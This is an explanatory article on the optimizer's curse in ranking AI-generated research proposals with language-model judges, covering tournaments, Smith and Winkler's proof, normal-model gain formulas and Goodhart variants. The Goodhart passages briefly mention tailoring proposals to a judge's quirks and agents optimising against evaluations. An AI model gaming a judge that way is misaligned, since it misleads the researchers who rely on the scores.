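# The optimizer's curse in selecting AI-generated research proposals

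## How AI systems produce and rank research proposals

Large language models can write research proposals that pose a question, put forward a hypothesis or a method, and describe the experiments that would test it. Several laboratories have built systems that write such proposals in bulk and then rank them, because no laboratory has the staff or computing time to carry them all out. The ranking comes from an imperfect judge, usually another language model, so it is subject to what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. When a judge scores many options with some error, the highest score is on average too high, even if the judge favours no particular option.

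In most of these systems, a model writes many proposals, and a judge scores each one or compares them in pairs to produce a ranking. The people in charge then fund or run the few at the top and drop the rest, usually without ever learning what the rest were worth. Systems can also work without a judge. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, note that most agents for machine learning research run every idea and keep what works. This is practical only when each run is short.

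### A thousand proposals and one experiment

For example, a team that works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend) might want a method for detecting when a model deceives its users. The team asks a group of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as web search, for 1,000 proposals. Another model reads the proposals and scores each one from 0 to 100. The team can run only one proposal, so it runs the one with the highest score.

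Each of the 1,000 proposals is a *candidate*. When a team chooses among experiments that agents have already finished, the finished results are the candidates. The *generator* is whatever produces them, here the group of agents, elsewhere perhaps a person. The *judge* is whatever assigns the scores. In the example it is a model, but a human reviewer, a panel or a benchmark (a fixed set of tests with automatic marking) can do the same job. A candidate's *true value* is what it would turn out to be worth if the team carried it out and fully assessed the outcome. The *scoring error* is the score minus the true value, so that

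score = true value + scoring error.

A proposal worth 60 points that receives 75 has a scoring error of +15. Errors are *noise* if they average out to zero and *systematic* if they don't, as when a judge gives a few extra points to any proposal that contains equations.

A proposal's true value can be hard to measure even once it is defined. In some fields, a single number comes close to capturing it. For example, Bansal and colleagues tested one of the ideas they had collected, which was to add a second model to a text classifier and average the two sets of predictions. The classifier's log loss (a measure of error) fell from 0.432 to 0.361. A proposal for detecting deception has no comparable number. It might lead to a detector that works on this year's models but fails on next year's, and the team would have to decide how much that was worth.

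In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. They had no outcomes to check the ratings against, so they used the researchers' preferences as the standard. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the final benchmark keeps only 92 pairs of proposals, chosen for high agreement. Models matched the resulting preferences less often than human researchers did. Baig and colleagues say that choosing well matters because some proposals are far more important or tractable than others, and a poor first choice can waste a great deal of time.

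### Ranking by tournament

Google's Co-Scientist has a more elaborate way of judging proposals. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents, all built on Google's Gemini models, that write and compare hypotheses. A scientist first states a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints. A generation agent then searches the literature and drafts hypotheses. A reflection agent reviews the drafts as a journal referee would and rejects the plainly flawed ones. The remaining hypotheses compete against one another in a tournament.

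The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. In each match, a model compares two hypotheses and picks the better one. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result is an upset. In chess, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Because matches take computing time, Co-Scientist compares hypotheses near the top through simulated debates of several turns about novelty, correctness and testability, and gives those lower down a single quick comparison. It is also more likely to match similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and high-ranking ones.

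An evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the top-ranked ones. These join the originals in the pool and have to win matches of their own. A meta-review agent summarizes the criticisms that recur in reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round, so later hypotheses are generated with the judge's earlier criticisms in the prompt.

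This makes the system's own evidence of progress hard to interpret. Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals, divided each run into ten equal periods, and found that both the best rating and the average rating of the top ten hypotheses rose from the first period to the last. The hypotheses may have improved, come to suit the judge better, or both. The judge and the generator were the same family of model, since all the agents ran on Gemini 2.0. The ratings don't show how much each explanation contributed to the rise. Gottweis and colleagues caution that Elo here is an automatic evaluation with no independent ground truth.

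Biomedical experts provided outside evidence on 11 research goals. They ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the margin was thin, since four systems of equal quality would each average 2.5.

The system also ranked existing drugs for possible new use against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked candidates for testing on cancer cells, and three of the five inhibited the cells. From a second list, restricted to drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this cancer, experts picked three, and one worked. All eight drugs had passed both the tournament and expert selection. Without tests of low-ranked drugs for comparison, it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. Success in cell culture is also an imperfect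 measure of a drug's true value. Binimetinib, one of the three successes from the first list, had shown limited efficacy on its own in an earlier trial with heavily pretreated patients.

Google has since extended the approach. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), published in May alongside a new version of the paper in *Nature*, says the system can explore thousands of research directions and announces a tool that makes it available to individual researchers.

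Other groups have built simpler tournaments. The system in *EvoSci* (2026) pairs up ideas and tells a model that a top AI conference accepted one of the two and rejected the other. The idea that the model picks as the accepted one gets a point, and the points after five rounds determine the ranking. The prompt forces a choice even between two bad ideas. Elo has a similar limitation, because the best hypothesis in a poor pool still gets a high rating. *EvoScientist* (2026) also uses Elo, with novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity as criteria, on the grounds that pairwise comparison gives a stable ranking from noisy judgments and does not require calibrated scores. Random errors do partly cancel over many matches, but systematic errors, such as a judge's preference for confident prose, persist.

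### The price of a proposal and the price of a verdict

AI systems can now generate research proposals cheaply. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude agents in parallel on an open alignment problem, how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a total cost of roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour, which covered running experiments as well as devising them. If each of the 1,000 proposals in the example took an agent a full hour, they would cost $22,000 in total, and proposals that exist only on paper should cost much less. A single author with an automated assistant, without the resources of a large company, can also produce several complete alignment papers within half an hour. Some of them rest on assumptions that fail, and the author then has to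 work out who will read them and pick the good ones.

Reading the proposals takes the most time in selecting them. At ten minutes each, one researcher would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read a pool of 1,000, and ten minutes is not long for deciding whether a research plan will work. In Co-Scientist's leukaemia study, the system had already done most of the sorting, but an expert still spent roughly three hours reviewing the results and choosing what to test, compared with less than an hour setting the goal. The laboratory work took additional time.

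STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. Citing AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them, its programme committee now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

A model can also read the proposals, and scoring 1,000 of them this way costs little, but scores that the team has good reason to trust remain expensive. According to Google DeepMind, most of Co-Scientist's computation already goes into verifying hypotheses by checking claims against the literature and scientific databases. These checks catch contradictions with existing knowledge, but they don't establish whether a new idea works. *Scientist World* (2026), which introduces a testing ground for AI research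 systems, judges research by experiments because ideas that impress on paper might fail in execution.

Wen and colleagues encountered this problem in a setting close to the running example. During development, they had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Agents working from this pool made much worse progress than when they started with a loosely stated direction and developed ideas as they went. The ideas in the pool clustered in a few directions, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents committed to one of them kept using computing time on it that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. These observations are preliminary and did not come from a controlled experiment, but they concern proposals that agents actually tried.

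The resources needed to evaluate a proposal reliably depend heavily on the field. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate immediately using few resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Machine learning lies somewhere between. Bansal and colleagues describe proposing ideas as fast and requiring few resources, but training runs as slow, so they tested whether models can forecast the results. The best forecaster accounted for about half of the variation.

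Some alignment proposals can be tested quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each agent proposes a training method, trains a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and evaluates it on publicly available safety benchmarks. Wen and colleagues also report that understanding and verifying their agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing the solutions would have, so judging does not always take more effort than generating. But those solutions came with experimental results, on a problem that Wen and colleagues had picked because a test could grade it, whereas the team with 1,000 untried proposals for detecting deception has only the judge's scores. Somebody also had to build the test, and Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations that agents can optimise against without overfitting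 to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

### The winning score

Suppose those scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The top score will then probably be near 82, because the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A proposal can score that high because it is excellent or because the judge overrated it, and the top-scoring proposal is typically both better than average and overrated.

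The team has two reasons to worry. The 82 may overstate what the proposal is worth, which matters when the team decides how much to spend on it and what to promise a funder. One of the other 999 may also have been the better choice. The first problem can occur without the second. For example, a judge that added 20 points to every score would give the team a badly inflated figure but still lead it to the right proposal. To address either problem, the team has to know how much of the winning score is merit and how much is error.

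## What the optimizer's curse says and why it holds

The standard statement of the optimizer's curse comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), written for decision analysts, who advise organisations by estimating what each option would be worth. The paper opens with an executive whose analysts recommend a promising investment. The analysis looks fair to her, but she doubts the forecast because earlier recommendations turned out somewhat worse than predicted. Her doubts are reasonable even if the analysts did nothing wrong.

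### The result and its assumption

Write the true values of the N candidates as μ_1, …, μ_N and their scores as V_1, …, V_N. Smith and Winkler assume that each score is unbiased given the true values:

E[V_i | μ_1, …, μ_N] = μ_i for every candidate i.

Here E means the average over the judge's scoring errors, and the vertical bar means "given". If the judge could forget the pool and score it afresh many times, each candidate's scores would average out to that candidate's own true value. Now let w be the candidate with the highest score. The optimizer's curse is that

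E[V_w − μ_w | μ_1, …, μ_N] ≥ 0.

In words, the winner's disappointment (its score minus its true value) is never negative on average. In a single pool it can be.

The theorem assumes that scores are unbiased for each proposal, not just on average across the pool. Suppose a judge gives 50 to every proposal in a pool whose true values average 50. Its errors cancel across the pool, but it underrates every proposal worth more than 50 and overrates every one worth less. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 also can't be exactly unbiased at the top of the scale unless it makes no errors there, because a proposal worth 100 can get a score that is too low but not one that is too high. Scores and true values must also be on the same scale. Co-Scientist's Elo ratings measure hypotheses only relative to one another, so subtracting a true value from a rating is meaningless until someone converts one to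 the other's scale.

Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as what an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. They write that the estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting project when finding the true value would cost millions. The true value is already an average over good and bad luck in carrying out the option. That luck comes after the scoring and doesn't affect which option is chosen, so it makes individual outcomes more variable without changing the average disappointment.

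### The proof

The proof compares the winner with b, the candidate whose true value is highest. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in three lines, which in the present notation are:

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b, because the best candidate is worth at least as much as the winner.

V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b, because the winner scored at least as high as the best candidate.

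E[V_w − μ_w] ≥ E[V_b − μ_b] = 0, because the best candidate's score is unbiased.

For example, suppose the winner scored 82 and is worth 70, while the best candidate scored 73 and is worth 75. The winner's disappointment, its score minus its value, is 12. The winner's score minus the best candidate's value is 7, and the best candidate's score minus its own value is −2. In another pool the judge might overrate the best candidate, but the judge's errors on the best candidate average zero over many pools, and in every pool the winner's disappointment is at least as large as that error.

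Even if the judge's error averages zero for every candidate, it doesn't average zero for the winner, w, because the errors help determine which candidate wins. A candidate that the judge happens to overrate is more likely to become w. By contrast, b is settled before the judge scores anything, so its error still averages zero. A team that picked a proposal at random, or always ran the seventeenth on the list, would have an expected disappointment of zero.

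The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or be independent, or the judge to be equally noisy about every candidate. It also applies when a team runs its top five proposals instead of one. The five selected proposals have a total score at least as high as that of the five truly best, and a total true value no higher, so the same three lines of proof apply to the totals.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the inequality is strict if there is any chance that the truly best option is not picked. If several candidates tie for best, b can be any one of them, and the inequality is strict if b does not always get the top score. For example, none of three equally good proposals with independent errors will always get the top score, so the curse applies to them even though choosing any of them would not be a mistake.

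Smith and Winkler use a simple example to show both the curse and when it disappears. Two alternatives are equally valuable, and the analyst overestimates or underestimates each by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the two errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, the estimates always tie. Both are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero.

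Real judges may also overestimate the options in general, which adds to the disappointment. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) note that many empirical studies have found the top-ranked options to be worth less than estimated, and that people have explained this by over-optimism or deliberate misrepresentation. Selection would produce some of the shortfall even if the estimates were unbiased, so they build models to estimate how much comes from each cause. A disappointing record is therefore weak evidence that the judges were biased, and training them to be more cautious would remove only part of the shortfall.

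### Three worthless alternatives

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. To show that the bias can be large, Smith and Winkler consider three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each alternative's score has an independent, normally distributed error (one that follows a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. All three scores fall below zero one time in eight, so the winner's score is above zero the other seven times. The highest score averages 0.85, and because the winner is worth zero, the average disappointment is also 0.85.

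The average overestimate is proportional to the noise in the judge's scores. If three proposals were each worth 50 and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 10, the winning score would average about 58.5. The overestimate also grows with the number of equally good proposals, but more and more slowly, averaging 1.03 standard deviations for four and 1.54 for ten. The example also appears in a standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

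Three identical alternatives are an extreme case, because even a perfect judge couldn't tell them apart. Smith and Winkler then change the true values to −Δ, 0 and +Δ and keep the errors the same. As the separation Δ grows, the best alternative gets the highest score more often. If it always did, the average disappointment would be zero, because its score is unbiased.

The paper's figures for this case are wrong because of a mistake in the simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces them. At a separation of 1.0, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. The wrong numbers still circulate, for instance in the pages of the paper that Ben-Haim reprints. The middle two columns below give corrected results for some of the separations, and the last column follows from the same set-up.

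| Separation Δ | Average disappointment | Chance that the best alternative wins | Average value lost by not picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

On the corrected figures, almost two thirds of the disappointment remains when true values differ by as much as the judge's typical error, whereas on the original figures it would nearly disappear. The difference has to be about twice the typical error to bring the disappointment down to a quarter.

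The last column gives the average loss from choosing a worse alternative. At a separation of 1.0, the middle alternative wins about 22% of the time, at a loss of 1, and the worst wins about 5% of the time, at a loss of 2, for an average of 0.32. When the alternatives are identical, the disappointment is at its largest but the loss is zero, because no choice can be wrong. The loss is greatest at a separation of about 0.8, where the alternatives differ enough for the choice to matter but not enough for the judge to get it right reliably. At larger separations, both the loss and the disappointment decline.

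At a separation of 1.0, the winning score averages 1.22, and the mistaken 0.22 is the amount by which that exceeds the best alternative's true value. The old figure at 2.0 fits the same pattern, so the faulty simulation probably subtracted the best alternative's true value instead of the winner's. Adding the 0.32 lost through wrong choices gives the correct 0.54. The same two parts appear in the first two lines of the proof, where the winner's score is on average higher than the best alternative's true value and the winner's own true value is on average lower.

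### Earlier versions and the name

People noticed the effect long before it had this name. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a note by Brown (1974) on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. A company sees how its estimates turn out only for the projects it pursued, and it chose those because their estimates were high.

Ten years later, Harrison and March (1984) treated the matter more generally in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. They defined "postdecision surprise" as a decision's outcome minus what the decision maker expected, so a disappointment of 12 points is a surprise of −12. Smith and Winkler adopted the concept, gave the optimizer's curse its name, and proposed correcting for it by combining each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it.

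The name "optimizer's curse" seems to have helped the idea get noticed. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, reports that he and his co-authors published an article with much the same content a year after Smith and Winkler. Both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a statistical method that estimates many related quantities together. He says his article has had three citations in 20 years and wonders whether its dry title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", was the reason.

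### Related effects

The *winner's curse* in auctions is the idea closest to the optimizer's curse, and it was published earlier. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land that is worth about the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts' estimate, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to win. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes a version in which the winner loses money from one in which the winner makes a smaller profit than expected. He describes an experiment in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, yet the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01.

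Thaler's milder version of the winner's curse involves the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse, except that many people estimate one object instead of one judge estimating many. An auction requires rivals, but a student who looked over ten jars alone and took the one that seemed fullest would still face the optimizer's curse. In theory, bidders should be more cautious when they have more rivals. In experiments by Kagel and Levin that Thaler reviews, bidders made money in groups of three to five, but in groups of six or seven they bid more aggressively and lost money. A bidder can avoid the loss by bidding less. The team with 1,000 proposals isn't paying a price that depends on the score, so if it is going to run one proposal in any case, an inflated score may do no harm beyond a bad forecast.

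Selection can inflate a score even when there is only one proposal. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, considers a decision maker who accepts any prospect whose estimate exceeds a threshold. (In economics, a satisficer is someone who settles for what is good enough.) Suppose a proposal is worth 70, the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the rule is to fund anything that scores above 70. The proposal gets funded half the time, and when it does, its score averages 78. Marks calls this the most general of the three curses. There is a good case for that, at least when errors are independent, because the top-scored candidate in a pool has also exceeded a threshold, the highest score among its competitors.

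*Regression to the mean* is the tendency for an extreme measurement to go with a less extreme value of a correlated variable. It can occur without selection or measurement error. For example, the sons of very tall fathers are on average shorter than their fathers, even when everyone's height is measured correctly. It also occurs at the other extreme, where the sons of very short fathers tend to be taller than their fathers. In a pool of noisily scored proposals, the lowest score is on average too low for the same reason that the highest is too high, but the low score doesn't lead to disappointment because nobody runs that proposal.

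*Survivorship bias* arises when failures are missing from the data being studied. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* measures how much a study overstates the average performance of investment funds when it leaves out those that have closed. The bias grows from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years, because funds tend to close after several bad years. Restoring the closed funds to the data removes this bias, but complete data would not remove the optimizer's curse. Even if a team keeps all 1,000 proposals and their scores on file, the top score is still inflated.

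*Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is broader. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. In work on AI alignment it usually refers to what goes wrong when someone optimises a measure that only stands in for the real goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four kinds:

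- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. This happens even with a fixed pool of proposals that nobody has tailored to the judge.
- *Extremal*: the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, and a judge that is accurate about ordinary proposals may be wrong about very unusual ones.
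- *Causal*: someone changes the measure without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. Adding equations to a proposal because the judge likes them would be a case of this.
- *Adversarial*: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the measure. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

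The optimizer's curse is an example of the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's model selects everything above a threshold, which is closer to Marks's case, but picking the maximum has the same effect. The other three kinds generally violate Smith and Winkler's assumption that errors average zero given the true value. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how much they can inflate the winning score, and the inflation can be much larger than the judge's noise alone would cause.

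Some people doubt that the regressional kind belongs on the list. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* says that the name *Goodhart's law* suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, whereas this is just the error that any imperfect measure leaves behind. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental kind because it affects every inexact measure. But they also define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between measure and goal, and in their model of the regressional kind, that relationship doesn't collapse if the goal and the noise both follow bell curves. A higher score still goes with a higher true value on average. The average gap between the two grows steadily with the score, and anyone who knows how noisy the judge is and how much the candidates differ can calculate it in advance.

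## How judge noise and the number of candidates set the size of the bias

Calculating the size of the bias requires three numbers: how much the candidates truly differ, how noisy the judge is, and how many candidates there are. Smith and Winkler's theorem uses none of them, so it gives only the direction of the bias. Finding the size also means assuming a distribution for the true values and the errors, usually a normal distribution for both. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply this normal model to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best.

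### The normal model

Each candidate's true value μ_i comes from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The judge's error on each candidate comes from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation e. As before, the score V_i is the sum of the true value and the error. The errors are independent of one another and of the true values.

Start with the winner's score. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance s² + e² and standard deviation √(s² + e²). The winning score is the largest of N draws from this distribution. Let k(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then on average

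winner's score − pool average = k(N) · √(s² + e²).

Next, consider how much of this excess is real. If a proposal scores ten points above average, some of the ten points probably reflect merit and the rest luck. When both distributions are normal, the expected split is the same for every score, and it follows the variances:

E[μ_i | V_i] = m + h² · (V_i − m), where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The quantity h² is the judge's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true value. It is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge that makes no errors. The formula also applies to the winner. The other candidates' true values and errors are independent of the winner's, so once the winner's score is known, their lower scores add no information about its true value.

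The winner's excess therefore divides into two parts:

true gain = h² · k(N) · √(s² + e²)

disappointment = (1 − h²) · k(N) · √(s² + e²)

The true gain is how much better the winner is, on average, than a candidate picked at random.

The proposal that scored 82 came from a pool of 1,000 whose scores averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If the true values and the judge's errors have the same standard deviation, h² is 0.5 and the proposal is worth about 66 on average. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, h² is 0.1 and the proposal is worth about 53. The scores look the same in both cases, because their variance gives only the sum s² + e². To estimate s² and e² separately, the team needs other evidence, such as a second, independent set of scores for the same proposals.

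The formula for the true gain also has a simpler form. Since h² · √(s² + e²) equals s · h,

true gain = k(N) · s · h.

Here k(N) · s is the best available gain, which a judge without errors would achieve by picking the best candidate. The factor h, the square root of the reliability, is the correlation between scores and true values. (Their covariance is s², and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, s and √(s² + e²), gives h.) When a score is one standard deviation above average, the true value is, on average, h standard deviations above average. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.5 with true value therefore achieves half the best available gain, whether it chooses among four candidates or 10,000.

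### How the maximum grows with the pool

There is no simple formula for k(N), but *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral that a computer can evaluate. For the maximum it becomes

k(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of draws that fall below x. Any of the N draws can be the largest, and the other N − 1 must all fall below it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to N = 200. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which differs from the exact value by less than 0.01 at both 1,000 and 10,000.

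| Candidates N | k(N) | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

The first 100 candidates raise the expected maximum by 2.5 standard deviations, and the next 9,900 raise it by only 1.3 more. Growth is slow because the bell curve thins out quickly. About one draw in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, but only about one in 32,000 is more than 4 above it.

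The last column of the table comes from a rough version of this argument. The share of draws beyond x falls roughly like exp(−x²/2), and the largest of N draws should lie near the point that about one draw in N exceeds. Setting N · exp(−x²/2) equal to 1 gives x = √(2 ln N). *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof that k(N) never exceeds this value. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls the estimate "hopelessly inaccurate" for small pools, and it is 62% too high at N = 4. At N = 10,000 it is still 11% too high.

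### Gain and disappointment

The next table gives the formulas' results for pools of different sizes, with s = 1, so every figure is in units of the spread of true values. With e = 1, the judge's typical error is as large as the typical difference in merit, and with e = 3 it is three times as large.

| Candidates N | Best available gain | True gain, e = 1 | Disappointment, e = 1 | True gain, e = 3 | Disappointment, e = 3 |
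|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 2.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.03 | 9.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 1.22 | 10.96 |

Adding candidates raises both the winner's expected merit and the expected error in its score, in a fixed ratio of s² to e². Under the noisier judge, the disappointment is nine times the true gain in every row. Going from 100 proposals to 10,000 increases both by 54%. In this model, a larger pool therefore never lowers the expected merit of the chosen proposal, but the winning score overstates that merit by more.

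The loss from judge noise can also be much smaller than the disappointment. With 100 candidates and e = 3, the winner's score overstates its value by 7.14. A perfect judge would have gained 2.51 and the noisy judge gained 0.79, so the noise reduced the gain by only 1.71. The rest of the disappointment arises because the winner's score was higher than the value of even the best proposal in the pool.

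Noise usually matters more than the number of candidates. Choosing from 10,000 candidates with a judge of e = 3 yields a gain of 1.22, slightly less than choosing from 16 with a judge of e = 1. Averaging nine independent scores of each proposal divides the error variance by nine, which turns e = 3 into e = 1. Scoring 16 proposals nine times each takes only 144 readings, yet it yields slightly more gain than scoring 10,000 proposals once each. It also cuts the disappointment from 10.96 to 1.25. The nine scores must have independent errors, though, and repeated scores from one model may not.

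Lee and colleagues make a similar comparison between two judges of machine learning programs. Each judge reads two programs and predicts which will perform better when run. A general-purpose language model was right on 61.5% of pairs, and a model that Lee and colleagues trained on the results of 5,000 pairs was right on 79.4%. In the normal model, the share of correct pairs is 1/2 + arcsin(h)/π, so these accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.35 and 0.80. The weaker judge would need 907 candidates to match what the stronger one achieves with eight. (Using √(2 ln N) as if it were exact for the weaker judge would suggest only 175.)

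The figure of 907 is only illustrative, because the two accuracies come from different test sets and many of the trained judge's test programs had also appeared in its training pairs. The trained judge's accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 test pairs in which neither program had appeared in training. If that accuracy is used, the weaker judge would need only about 100 candidates to match it. The required number changes so much because a modest increase in k(N) requires a very large increase in N.

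When the judge is already accurate, however, adding candidates can increase the gain more than reducing noise does. With s = 1 and e = 0.3, the correlation is 0.96, and removing the noise would add only 4% to the gain, while going from 100 candidates to 1,000 would add 29%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the resources needed to produce and score the extra candidates.

### The breeder's equation

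Geneticists have long used the same formula to predict how much a population will improve when breeders select the best plants or animals as parents. In its shortest form, the *breeder's equation* is R = h²S. S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average on the measured trait, R is how far their offspring are expected to exceed it, and h² is the trait's heritability. If the selected plants yield 10 kilograms more than average and heritability is 0.3, their offspring should yield about 3 kilograms more than average.

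*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* writes the gain as heritability times selection intensity times the standard deviation of the measured trait. Selection intensity corresponds to k(N), so this matches h² · k(N) · √(s² + e²). *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* uses the other form, k(N) · s · h, where h is the accuracy of selection, meaning the correlation between an individual's true breeding value and its estimate.

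Breeders have the same two options as the team with 1,000 proposals. They can raise heritability with better trials or more replication, or raise selection intensity by testing more candidates or keeping fewer. But part of the "error" in breeding is a real difference between plants, whereas a proposal's scoring error exists only in the judgment. A plant in good soil does yield more, but its offspring don't inherit the soil.

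### How the correlation rule fits data

In *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) derive the rule that a judge achieves a share h of the best available gain, and compare it with results from AI video generators. On 192 scenes that tested physical realism, going from 4 candidate videos to 16 raised the quality of the best one by 9.2 points, but the automatic judges they tried did not reliably find the better videos. Across scene types and pool sizes, the correlation between scores and quality accounted for about 63% of the variation in the judges' share of the available gain. This relationship was weaker when carried over from one video generator to another.

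The correlation must be measured among the candidates in the pool. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all replies, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Picking the top-scored reply achieved 21% of the available gain, whereas the rule would give 47% with the first correlation and 27% with the second. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts whose replies were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing among replies to one prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and tied about two thirds of the pairs, so many choices were random. Similarly, a judge of research proposals might know which fields are promising and still be poor at ranking 1,000 proposals on detecting deception.

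Bansal and colleagues apply the rule to forecasts of machine learning results. Their best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for 49% of the variance, so its top-ranked idea should achieve √0.49, or 70%, of the best idea's gain. The figures for the other four models are 64%, 62%, 42% and 36%. These percentages are calculated from the formula, not measured on ideas the models picked.

They may also be too high for an ordinary pool. Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide range of outcomes, so they asked for half of the ideas to make the result worse. This probably increased s, which affects reliability as much as e does. If the true values varied half as much and the forecaster's noise stayed the same, the forecaster's share would fall from 70% to 44%. A correlation measured on a mixture of good and bad ideas therefore overstates how well the same judge would choose among ideas that all seriously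 aim to improve the result.

The forecasts were also conservative. For an actual change of 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking or the true gain, but it does change the disappointment. Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that actual changes averaged about 80% of what Opus 5.5 forecast. If the forecasts had been unbiased with the same correlation, actual changes would have averaged only 49% of the forecast.

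### What the formulas depend on

The fixed split between merit and error follows from assuming unbiased scores, equal noise, independence and normal tails. Later sections relax each of the last three assumptions.

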